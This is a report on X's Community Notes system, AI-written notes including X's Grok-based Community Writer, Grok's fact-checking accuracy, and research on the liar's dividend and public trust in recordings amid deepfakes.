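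According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X displays a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further conditions are met. In an invented example, two notes have 100 ratings each, μ is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous (so i_u is zero). Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1.

| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | All raters | f_n | i_n | Result |
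|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 82% | −0.45 | 0.35 | Not displayed |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | Displayed |

Note A's average rating is 1.0 on the left and 0.1 on the right. Matching both requires 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1.0 and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.1, so i_n is 0.35. The viewpoint term accounts for most of the note's popularity. Note B is less popular overall, but politics can't explain its support, so all of that support counts toward i_n.

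Agreement between people who usually disagree is valuable because, like two unconnected witnesses who film the same event, they are less likely to share a mistake. The crowd score on r/RealOrAI does not account for who usually agrees with whom.

The software also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is the same as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. With 100 ratings, note B's score would fall from 0.50 to 0.46, which still passes. With 20 equally good ratings, its score would be just under 0.35, and X would not display it. The note would need 36 such ratings to pass.

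Consensus can also fail when the facts are clear. In 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, and several right-wing influencers amplified a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Law enforcement officials and the Associated Press, whose changing totals had started the rumour, disputed the claim. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that people and AI writers proposed notes, but none got through the rating process. A missing note is therefore weak evidence that a post is accurate, especially on a partisan subject.

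### What notes achieve, and how late they arrive

The best evidence on whether notes work comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*. They tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023 with a proposed note, of which X displayed a note on 6,753. For each post with a displayed note, they combined several posts without one into a comparison whose reposts, likes, replies and views had followed the same course as that post's until the note appeared. They then measured how far the two diverged over the next 48 hours.

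| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The columns differ because notes appear late. If a note nearly halves later reposts but reduces the total by only 11.4%, about three-quarters of the reposts must have happened before it appeared. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours between a post and the display of its note, and a research estimate that roughly 80% of engagement has already happened by then.

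In July 2026, Musk said that X would send people direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). Such messages could show the note to people who saw a post before the note was added, which writing notes faster can't do.

X displays about 9% of proposed notes, and most of the others stay in a category called "Needs More Ratings". Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes in that category that met the main scoring conditions except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had good enough ratings on average and just needed more of them, but 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings that counted after their first day.

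Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already displayed. In a replay of past data, this would have added almost 36,000 notes, which raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's system chose. But it displayed the notes that both systems chose a median of only 0.9 hours sooner, and it missed about a quarter of X's choices. Loosening the rules also affects security. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted.

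Community notes seem to be accurate where anyone has checked them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But that subject has a large published literature, and a note about a video filmed an hour ago often has no comparable sources to cite.

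### Notes on AI-generated pictures and video

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 150,000 pairs of posts and notes about misleading pictures or videos. Most involved real media with a false description. About 16% of the image cases and 13% of the video cases involved AI-generated media, and these shares were rising.

The median time to a first proposed note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for real videos with false captions. Once a note was written, raters agreed more easily on the AI videos. About 36% of those posts got a note on which raters reached a verdict, compared with roughly 30% of the others. The difference was much smaller for images. The delay matters because AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of image posts as in the whole collection.

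Chrysidis and colleagues sorted the posts partly by what the notes said about them. If a note wrongly called a real video AI-generated, the post could end up in the AI category, so the figures can't show how often contributors make that mistake.

A wrong note can do damage even if X never displays it. In October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC posted video of a large protest in Boston, and somebody proposed a note that wrongly dated the current footage to 2017. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the draft never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a since-deleted post. People then accused MSNBC of manipulation.

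Community Notes is poorly designed to answer such accusations. Contributors can write a note saying a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent it from appearing beneath the post. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, found 2,981 such notes on posts that users had questioned. When opposition accounts called the photograph of the graves at Minab fake, contributors could have proposed notes on the accusers' posts, but they could not have placed a public note under the photograph saying it was real.

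### How AI writers got in

X opened Community Notes to automated writers in 2025, and the first one started on 2 September. Anyone may run one from an X account with a verified email address and phone number, provided that the account isn't already a contributor. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, describe how a new writer qualifies. X examines its latest 50 test notes:

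- At least 95% must have links that work.
- Software must clear at least 98% of harassment or abuse.
- A model that predicts whether raters will like a note must score enough of them well. It looks for notes that address the post's claim without adding opinion.

Human raters judge whether the note is true, since none of these tests checks that. The note is labeled as AI-written, and raters use the same scale as for any other note. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 had published a note for rating by June 2026, and 19 of those were still active.

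AI writers receive lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or less directly, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. The number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is its displayed notes minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes, mostly excluding those with too few ratings to judge. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

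Hobbyists and researchers built the early AI note writers. Young (2025), in *World's First AI Community Note*, reports that one team's notes were seen more than 700,000 times in three weeks. Li and Bakker ran another AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 by people on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes had usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When the same person rated an AI note and a human one on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest.

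The AI notes' advantage was small and came mostly from left-wing and centrist raters. The AI notes cited better sources and used more neutral language, but critical raters were more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the software had treated a joke as a serious claim. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI notes had little or no advantage. Li and Bakker's AI writer could not run a reverse image search or look for a watermark, two of the most useful checks on a suspicious picture.

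### Who writes the notes that readers see

AI writers' share of displayed notes rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May. At that point, a handful of anonymous outsiders seemed to have taken over the programme.

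X ran most of the accounts. In *Briefing*, an analysis written with Indicator's staff, DiResta (2026) found that six accounts using X's own software, the Community Writer, produced more than 90% of all AI-written notes in September 2026 and 55% of all displayed notes, whether by people or machines. X had revealed its role shortly before, when its engineers published a paper and the software's code.

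Anyone can recount the September shares, because X publishes every note and a file that shows which accounts joined as AI writers. The analysis took its other main figures, about 240,000 drafts and 3,600 displayed notes in June, from the engineers' paper. Adding up that paper's six categories of posts gives:

| Stage, 2–29 June 2026 | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for which the software drafted a note | 239,850 | |
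| Posts for which it submitted one | 40,050 | 17% |
| Posts on which X displayed one | 3,637 | 9% |

The first row counts posts, including some that the software tried more than once. It could write several candidate notes each time, so it probably produced well over 240,000 drafts. The 9% in the last row matches DiResta's finding that X's writers succeed about as often as other leading AI writers and less often than some prolific people. X's writers dominate largely because they write so many notes. DiResta adds that X can run its own models and search its own posts, while an outsider has to pay for both.

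### Do AI notes add to human ones or replace them?

The main arguments for AI writers are speed and coverage. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than before AI writers arrived. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes that survived on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. No human had proposed a note on 42% of all posts with a displayed note. The engineers take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another.

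Some of that increase replaced human work. If X displayed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived and 186 a year later, and its own accounts wrote 55% of the 186, then everyone else, including other AI writers, wrote about 84. So the number of displayed notes written by people probably fell by at least 16%.

Among people who began writing notes in the first half of 2023, 63% were still contributing six months later, compared with 44% of those who joined in late 2024, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. AI writers can't be the only reason, because most of that decline came before the first AI note. Indicator also describes research by Zhou and Hou, which found that requests, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok began answering questions on X in March 2025.

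AI writers could still worsen the loss of human writers. Laprevotte cites evidence that people whose first note is displayed are far more likely to write again, and newcomers now compete with software that can submit hundreds of notes a day. Losing human writers would also leave gaps in coverage, since no AI writer had proposed a note on 30% of the posts with a displayed note. DiResta's AI writer often can't open local election websites, because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) saw AI note writers as a complement to their work, not a substitute.

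Another worry is that the flood of notes will exhaust the volunteers who rate them. X's software submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day in June. So far the evidence is fairly reassuring. The Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes that month while using 22% of all ratings, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as other writers did. This is partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. DiResta found that 88% of all notes were waiting for more ratings. That share has been fairly stable for three years, but the number of waiting notes has grown with the total.

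### When the notes and the chatbot share a model

These figures don't address the objection that AI writers and screeners may share mistakes. The Community Writer drafts notes with two versions of Grok and screens them with customised Grok models. If Grok misreads a video when drafting a note, the screener may well make the same mistake. Six accounts running the same software count as one source, just as six copies of a clip would.

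In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes linked to a Grok reply. A user who doubts a post may also ask Grok about it, which helps put the post on the list from which Grok models write notes. A rater who then asks Grok whether the note is right is consulting the same source again. Human raters are the main independent check left, so it matters a great deal whether they open and read the page a note links to.

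X has also trained the writing model on people's ratings of which notes were helpful. This probably makes its notes clearer and better sourced. But this training rewards truth only as far as raters can recognise it, and they may find a mistake especially hard to reject when the note sounds confident and neutral and is well presented.

X has limited the danger in some ways by publishing the Community Writer's code, holding its accounts to the same quotas as other AI writers, and letting outsiders study all the ratings. Nobody seems to have measured how often Grok's mistakes get through every stage, but the open data would let someone try. X still sets the scoring formula, the entry tests and the quotas, and it also runs the largest writer. Community Notes was meant to move decisions about misinformation from the company to its users, and DiResta argues that X has taken much of that power back.

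### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many people ask a chatbot to check a post instead of using the notes. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language requests made between February and September 2025 for Grok or its rival Perplexity to check posts on X. Grok usually replies publicly within seconds.

The researchers compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version with 188 posts, cited by Wack and Warren, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, so the gap almost disappeared. These figures don't measure how often Grok was wrong, since the professionals often disagreed too, perhaps because many posts mix facts with opinion. On 13.6% of the posts that the two chatbots both judged, one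 answered "true" and the other "false".

Fast-moving news seems harder to fact-check. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, found that some of Grok's answers about the Israel-Iran war of June 2025 were inaccurate and contradictory (Chopra, 2025, *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*). Grok has improved since then, but even a better model can't look up facts that nobody has established yet.

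Grok reaches many posts that notes do not. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about in January and February 2026, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time. In a sample, Perplexity gave the same verdict on 84% of the posts Grok rated true and 80% of those it rated false, although two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistake.

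This makes Grok useful in a way that notes can't be, because a doubter can use it to confirm that something is real. But only about 30% of its answers named or linked to a source. Just 5% of the questions were about whether a picture or video was authentic, so the overall figures are weak evidence of how well it judges synthetic media. People's politics also affect whether they believe its answers. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional ones usually do, but that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently once they knew the answer came from Grok.

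### What other platforms copied

In 2025 Meta ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopted X's published algorithm for crowd-written notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, and YouTube has tested one. These notes are separate from the platforms' labels for AI-generated content.

Laprevotte reports that Meta displays only 6% of proposed notes and considers the system too slow and too open to manipulation to extend to more countries. Indicator's *Briefing* noted in February 2026 that Meta and TikTok, unlike X, do not release public data on their notes. Outsiders discovered how many Community Notes were written by X itself by comparing its engineers' paper and code with the public record of every note. On Facebook or TikTok, they would have to rely on what the company told them.

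## What general suspicion costs, and whether local repairs protect public knowledge

In 2018, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when the public knows that deepfakes exist. Voters who know about deepfakes may believe a politician who dismisses a genuine video as fake. It can take an investigator days to disprove a claim the politician made in one sentence.

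### Whether it pays to call evidence fake

The largest test is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, and 3,467 watched a video. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

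When participants had read about the scandal, both replies raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no reply. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to 32–34%. Members of the other party also became slightly more favorable. When participants had watched the video, the claim worked in only one of four tests, held in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, and only when the politician blamed opponents.

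Much of this advantage may have little to do with AI. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim did better than the apology, but not significantly better than the denial. Perhaps politicians have always gained by lying, or perhaps deepfakes have made plain denials more believable too. The video results are also old, since the last experiment ran the month ChatGPT appeared, long before anyone could generate convincing video from a text prompt.

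A newer experiment did find an effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think somebody had manipulated the clip.

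However, an apology accepts what the video shows, so it probably lowers ratings by itself. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference. The experiment is good evidence that a politician can get better ratings by lying than by confessing, but weaker evidence that people will disbelieve a video because a politician tells them to. No journalist or fact-checker answered the lie in either set of experiments, though one often would in real life.

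### The flag in Minneapolis

On 10 October 2026 Nafisa Fai, an Oregon county commissioner running for county chair, attended an event in Minneapolis. Right-wing accounts spread a video in which the American flag behind Fai was upside down. The Oregon Journalism Project, a local newsroom, looked into the video. According to its *Editor's Note, October 20*, a campaign supporter gave the newsroom a different video, with the flag the right way up. On 19 October the newsroom published a story calling the viral video a deepfake.

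After readers asked about the conflicting images, the newsroom obtained new ones, found that the flag really had been upside down, and withdrew the story the next day. The picture it had published as evidence was the manipulated one, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026).

The newsroom had two contradictory recordings, and it trusted the one from a person with a stake in the answer. Pictures from someone outside the campaign would have settled the matter before publication, as they did afterwards. But a deepfake aimed at a Somali immigrant candidate was a believable story in 2026, which may have made the extra check seem less necessary.

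People also call genuine videos fake when they have little to gain. In September 2025 Donald Trump said that a video of black bags dropping from a White House window was AI-generated. Black Dot Research concluded that the video was real and showed routine maintenance (*Is this video of black bags being thrown out*). Some people then took the president's claim as a reason to trust nothing they saw online. A year later somebody used a community note to call a genuine video of the actor Mel Gibson fake. Lead Stories ran the original through six detection tools and found press reports of the same remarks (*Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake*, 2026).

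### Who pays for the doubt

Public figures can usually survive a false accusation of fakery. Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users decided that he was an AI creation because of garbled English lettering on his blanket. Such lettering is common on cheap textiles, as Alimardani and Rigot point out, but Ismail spent hours trying to convince strangers that he existed. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation does its damage during the "interval of doubt" before anyone completes a check, so disproving it later doesn't prevent the harm.

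Doubt can also be physically dangerous. During the bombing of June 2025, many Iranians assumed their government was inventing the civilian deaths, because it had lied to them for decades. They also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, some of which were vague or wrong, and fake emergency alerts were circulating too. AI gave people who were already distrustful another reason to ignore a true warning.

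Even a fake that exaggerates a real atrocity can hurt the atrocity's victims. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence that the Iranian government had killed protesters that January. The killings had happened, but fact-checkers had to expose the picture as fake, and the government gained an example to cite when it dismissed authentic evidence.

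*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) examines a version of this problem at the International Criminal Court. A commander accused of giving an unlawful order on video might claim that someone cloned the voice. The claim can help the defence even if the judges never believe it, presumably because prosecutors must spend time and money answering it.

A court can order people to answer questions under oath about whether a recording is real, but someone who calls a video fake on social media rarely has to do so. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance software might be deepfakes. In a tentative ruling, the judge ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made them.

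### Better judgment or just more doubt

A campaign that makes people believe fewer fakes can seem successful while making them worse informed. As an invented example, suppose someone sees 90 genuine clips and 10 fakes, and at first believes 80% of the genuine clips and 60% of the fakes. The table compares two ways of halving the share of fakes they believe.

| | Genuine clips believed | Fakes believed | Correct judgments out of 100 | How much likelier they are to believe a genuine clip than a fake |
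|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 76 | 1.3 times |
| After learning to discriminate | 72 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 79 | 2.7 times |
| After learning to doubt everything | 36 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 43 | 1.3 times |

The last two rows would score the same in a study that showed people only fakes. Yet the general doubter is no better at telling fake clips from genuine ones, and now rejects 36 more of the genuine ones. With these figures, general doubt produces more correct judgments only if at least 58% of clips are fake.

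Simple warnings seem to produce general doubt. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos but made them more likely to call real political videos fake. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that belief in true statements fell along with belief in false ones.

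More specific teaching can avoid this. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five short lessons, including examples of common flaws and practice with feedback. The most effective lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. But the pictures dated from 2024 or earlier, and lessons about visible flaws become less useful as generators improve.

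Suspicion may also change how people look at a video. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that people's eye movements depended on whether they thought a video was real, but not significantly on whether it actually was. The paper suggests that doubters look for anomalies that would confirm their suspicion. The researchers asked participants to judge the videos, so the result may not apply to casual viewing.

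Doubt also doesn't fully protect the people whom fake videos target. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed some of 2,085 participants fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal. The videos hurt the politician's reputation, though fact-checks reduced the harm. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that such videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake. A suspicious voter could therefore excuse a guilty politician and still think less of an innocent one after seeing a fake video.

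People often doubt what they dislike. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied comments on a fake recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Most people who rejected the recording did so because it conflicted with their political views, and only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Those who rejected it were right, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording.

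Surveys show no sudden collapse in trust since generative AI arrived. Gallup found that 28% of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount in 2025, down from 40% in 2020, but the decline began decades ago. Across the dozens of countries in the Reuters Institute's annual survey, trust in news stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025, after a peak of 44% during the pandemic. In the experiments on the liar's dividend, calling a scandal fake did not lower trust in the media compared with saying nothing. However, someone can trust a newspaper and doubt a stranger's video, so questions about "the media" might not measure growing doubt about such videos. Players in Müller and Choong's listening game increasingly rejected real speech, which is more direct evidence of suspicion, though it comes from one game.

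### What recordings were for

Philosophers disagree about how much people lose when they can no longer trust recordings. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini notes that people learn most things from testimony, meaning what others tell them. Recordings can correct false testimony, as when a tape contradicts an official's account. They also discourage it, because people who might be on tape have a reason to be honest and careful. Rini calls this role a backstop, and fears that testimony will become less reliable if people stop believing recordings.

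Recordings can fail as a backstop against lying even while people still believe many of them. Suppose an official gains 10 units from a lie and loses 100 if it is exposed, so lying is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If someone records 20% of such lies and a recording convinces the public 90% of the time, the chance of exposure is 18%, and the official has reason to tell the truth. If recordings convince the public only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 8%, and lying becomes worthwhile.

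Rini's argument assumes that recordings can settle disputes, and recent cases support this only in part. In March 2026 people claimed that a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated because a blurry frame seemed to show six fingers. Many wondered whether he was alive, and *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how three videos failed to settle the question. In Oregon, by contrast, additional images of the flag corrected a false story within a day. Recordings seem to work better as a backstop when several unconnected people make them. Testing how often fear of a recording prevents a lie is much harder, because nobody can count the lies people decided not to tell.

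Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), asks how much information a video carries. This essentially depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the video is if the event happened, divided by how probable it is if the event didn't. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of having happened, and half of such events produce a convincing video. If a convincing video also appears in 1% of cases where the event didn't happen, seeing one raises the chance to 85%. If cheap fakes increase that 1% to 10%, the same video raises the chance only to 36%, so it carries less information even if nobody has been fooled yet.

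Videos from different sources carry different amounts of information. An agency that dismisses photographers for faking is much less likely to release a clip of an event if it didn't happen, so its clips can remain strong evidence while anonymous ones become nearly worthless. How much information a video carries also depends on how common fakes actually are, not on how common people think they are. Someone who wrongly believes that half of all videos are fake will ignore information that genuine ones still carry, which helps liars.

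Joshua Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) rejects the more catastrophic predictions about deepfakes. People have doctored photographs for almost as long as photography has existed. Habgood-Coote argues that recordings were trustworthy because photographers, editors and others followed social norms about how to make and use them. On this view, deepfakes are a real problem, but calling them an unprecedented apocalypse misdescribes the problem and encourages people to look for technical fixes when they need better social practices.

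Several cases fit this account. Nikon's cameras signed a picture they should not have signed, and *Der Spiegel* got manipulated pictures through agencies it trusted. In both cases the reliability of the evidence depended on the people and procedures behind it. But Habgood-Coote's premise also gives reasons to worry, because professional norms don't bind a stranger with a phone, who is now often the only witness to an airstrike. Norms were also easier to enforce when few people had the skill to make a convincing forgery. And where officials have lied for decades, as in Iran, there may be no sound practice left to rely on.

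The main disagreement is over whether good practices can survive without reliable recordings. Rini would expect them to decay, because editors catch dishonest witnesses partly by comparing their account with somebody else's footage. Habgood-Coote would reply that the footage was reliable because people followed good practices. Both could be right, in which case damage to either the recordings or the practices would weaken both.

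### When the community is everybody

A forum can choose its members and ban those who cheat. Its members usually want the same thing, such as a working program or a genuine watch. The public has no membership rules, and a banned liar can return under another name or move to another site. Some members of the public want others to stay confused. Reputation systems do little against an account that posts one fake about a war and disappears.

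Local rules can also move a problem elsewhere, as the watch forum that required crumpled notes may have done with its scammers. Stricter entry rules also turn away honest newcomers. A community's approval may mean little to outsiders, who don't know what its moderators checked. A published geolocation is more useful to them because they can repeat it, and so are Wikipedia's sourced articles, which most readers use without contributing.

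Even a public with good methods may lack the time to use them. The number of items that volunteers can check is

checks a day = volunteers × minutes each gives ÷ minutes per check.

If each check takes 20 minutes, 50 volunteers who each give an hour a day can check 150 items. If 1,000 items arrive daily, 850 go unchecked. Halving the time per check would raise the number checked to 300, but if the number of items then doubled, 1,700 would go unchecked.

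Volunteers can cover more of what people see by checking the most popular items. For example, the top 150 might receive 80% of all views. But nobody knows at first which items will become popular, and by the time it is obvious, many people have already seen them. On X, most reposts happen before a community note appears.

False accusations take up time that volunteers could spend checking other items. If volunteers had time for 150 checks and spent 100 of them on genuine items that people had called fake, only 50 would remain for everything else. Accusing someone of posting a fake takes a few seconds, but investigating the accusation takes 20 minutes. General suspicion therefore makes it easier for actual fakes to escape notice. According to anlen and Alimardani, the investigator Tal Hagin observed during the war in Iran that there was more material than even professional newsrooms could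 check.

### Why fewer people ask each other

Some of the communities that might do this work are shrinking. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* that new questions on Stack Overflow fell 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. December is usually quiet, so this comparison slightly overstates what is still a clear decline.

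Most of the people who left probably did so for convenience rather than because they had stopped trusting the answers. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11, and found that they used chatbots mainly for convenience. They had less confidence in a chatbot's accuracy than in a community's, and still went to communities with questions that were complicated or where trust mattered. But the researchers recruited many participants through such communities, so the sample probably underrepresented people who had given up on communities entirely.

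Comparing sites also suggests that chatbots drew people away more than distrust of AI-written posts did. Research by Burtch and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that visits to Stack Overflow fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release, while Reddit's more social communities held up better. A chatbot can replace a stranger who fixes code more easily than it can replace people someone enjoys talking to. If distrust were the main cause, Reddit's discussion groups should also have lost many people, because Reddit has had plenty of AI-written posts too.

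The public loses something in either case. An expert can correct a wrong answer on Stack Overflow, and thousands of people can read the correction. A chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches one person, and nobody else can notice the mistake. Chatbots also get much of their information from these sites, so a shortage of new answers could eventually make them less useful. But a site with fewer easy questions needs fewer volunteers, so its remaining members may have more time for the hard ones.

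### Reasons to expect adjustment

People have adjusted to easy photo manipulation before. When photo-editing software spread in the 1990s, news organisations wrote stricter rules and enforced them. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed a photographer who had merged two pictures from Iraq into one. In 2006, after bloggers noticed copied smoke in a photograph of Beirut, Reuters withdrew all 920 pictures it held from the photographer. Readers kept using news photographs, and most never had to learn to spot an edit. This supports Habgood-Coote's view, but the rules worked because the photographers had employers who could punish them.

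Spam is a closer comparison, since anyone can send it in huge numbers at almost no cost. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 85% of email in 2009 and a little under half in 2024. People kept using email without having to distrust every message because filters removed most spam before they saw it and mail providers began to check where messages came from. But these measures can make it hard for a small organisation that runs its own mail server to get its messages through.

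Spam filters could learn from user reports because most people recognise spam when they see it. User reports are less reliable for training a filter on synthetic media, because people who can't tell a fake video from a real one will pass their mistakes on to the filter. Wrongly blocking a genuine video of a massacre is also much worse than sending a newsletter to the spam folder.

AI may help most by making checks faster. If AI cut a 20-minute check to two minutes, the same 50 volunteers could check 1,500 items a day, more than the 1,000 that arrive. Models can already suggest where a photograph was taken, search satellite images and draft notes for people to rate. But Hagin told PolitiFact that people should open the sources a chatbot cites and never rely on its conclusion alone. Opening those sources would take up some of the two minutes.

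A case from Minneapolis also provides direct evidence that video can still establish what happened. In early 2026 federal agents there shot several residents, including Alex Pretti, who died. Somebody used AI to make an image from real footage of the killing look clearer and more dramatic, and people used the altered version to discredit the authentic evidence. Even so, Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights group WITNESS, considered the case proof that people "can still show what's real with video" (WITNESS, 2026). He also warned that those who want to discredit such footage only need to cast doubt on it.
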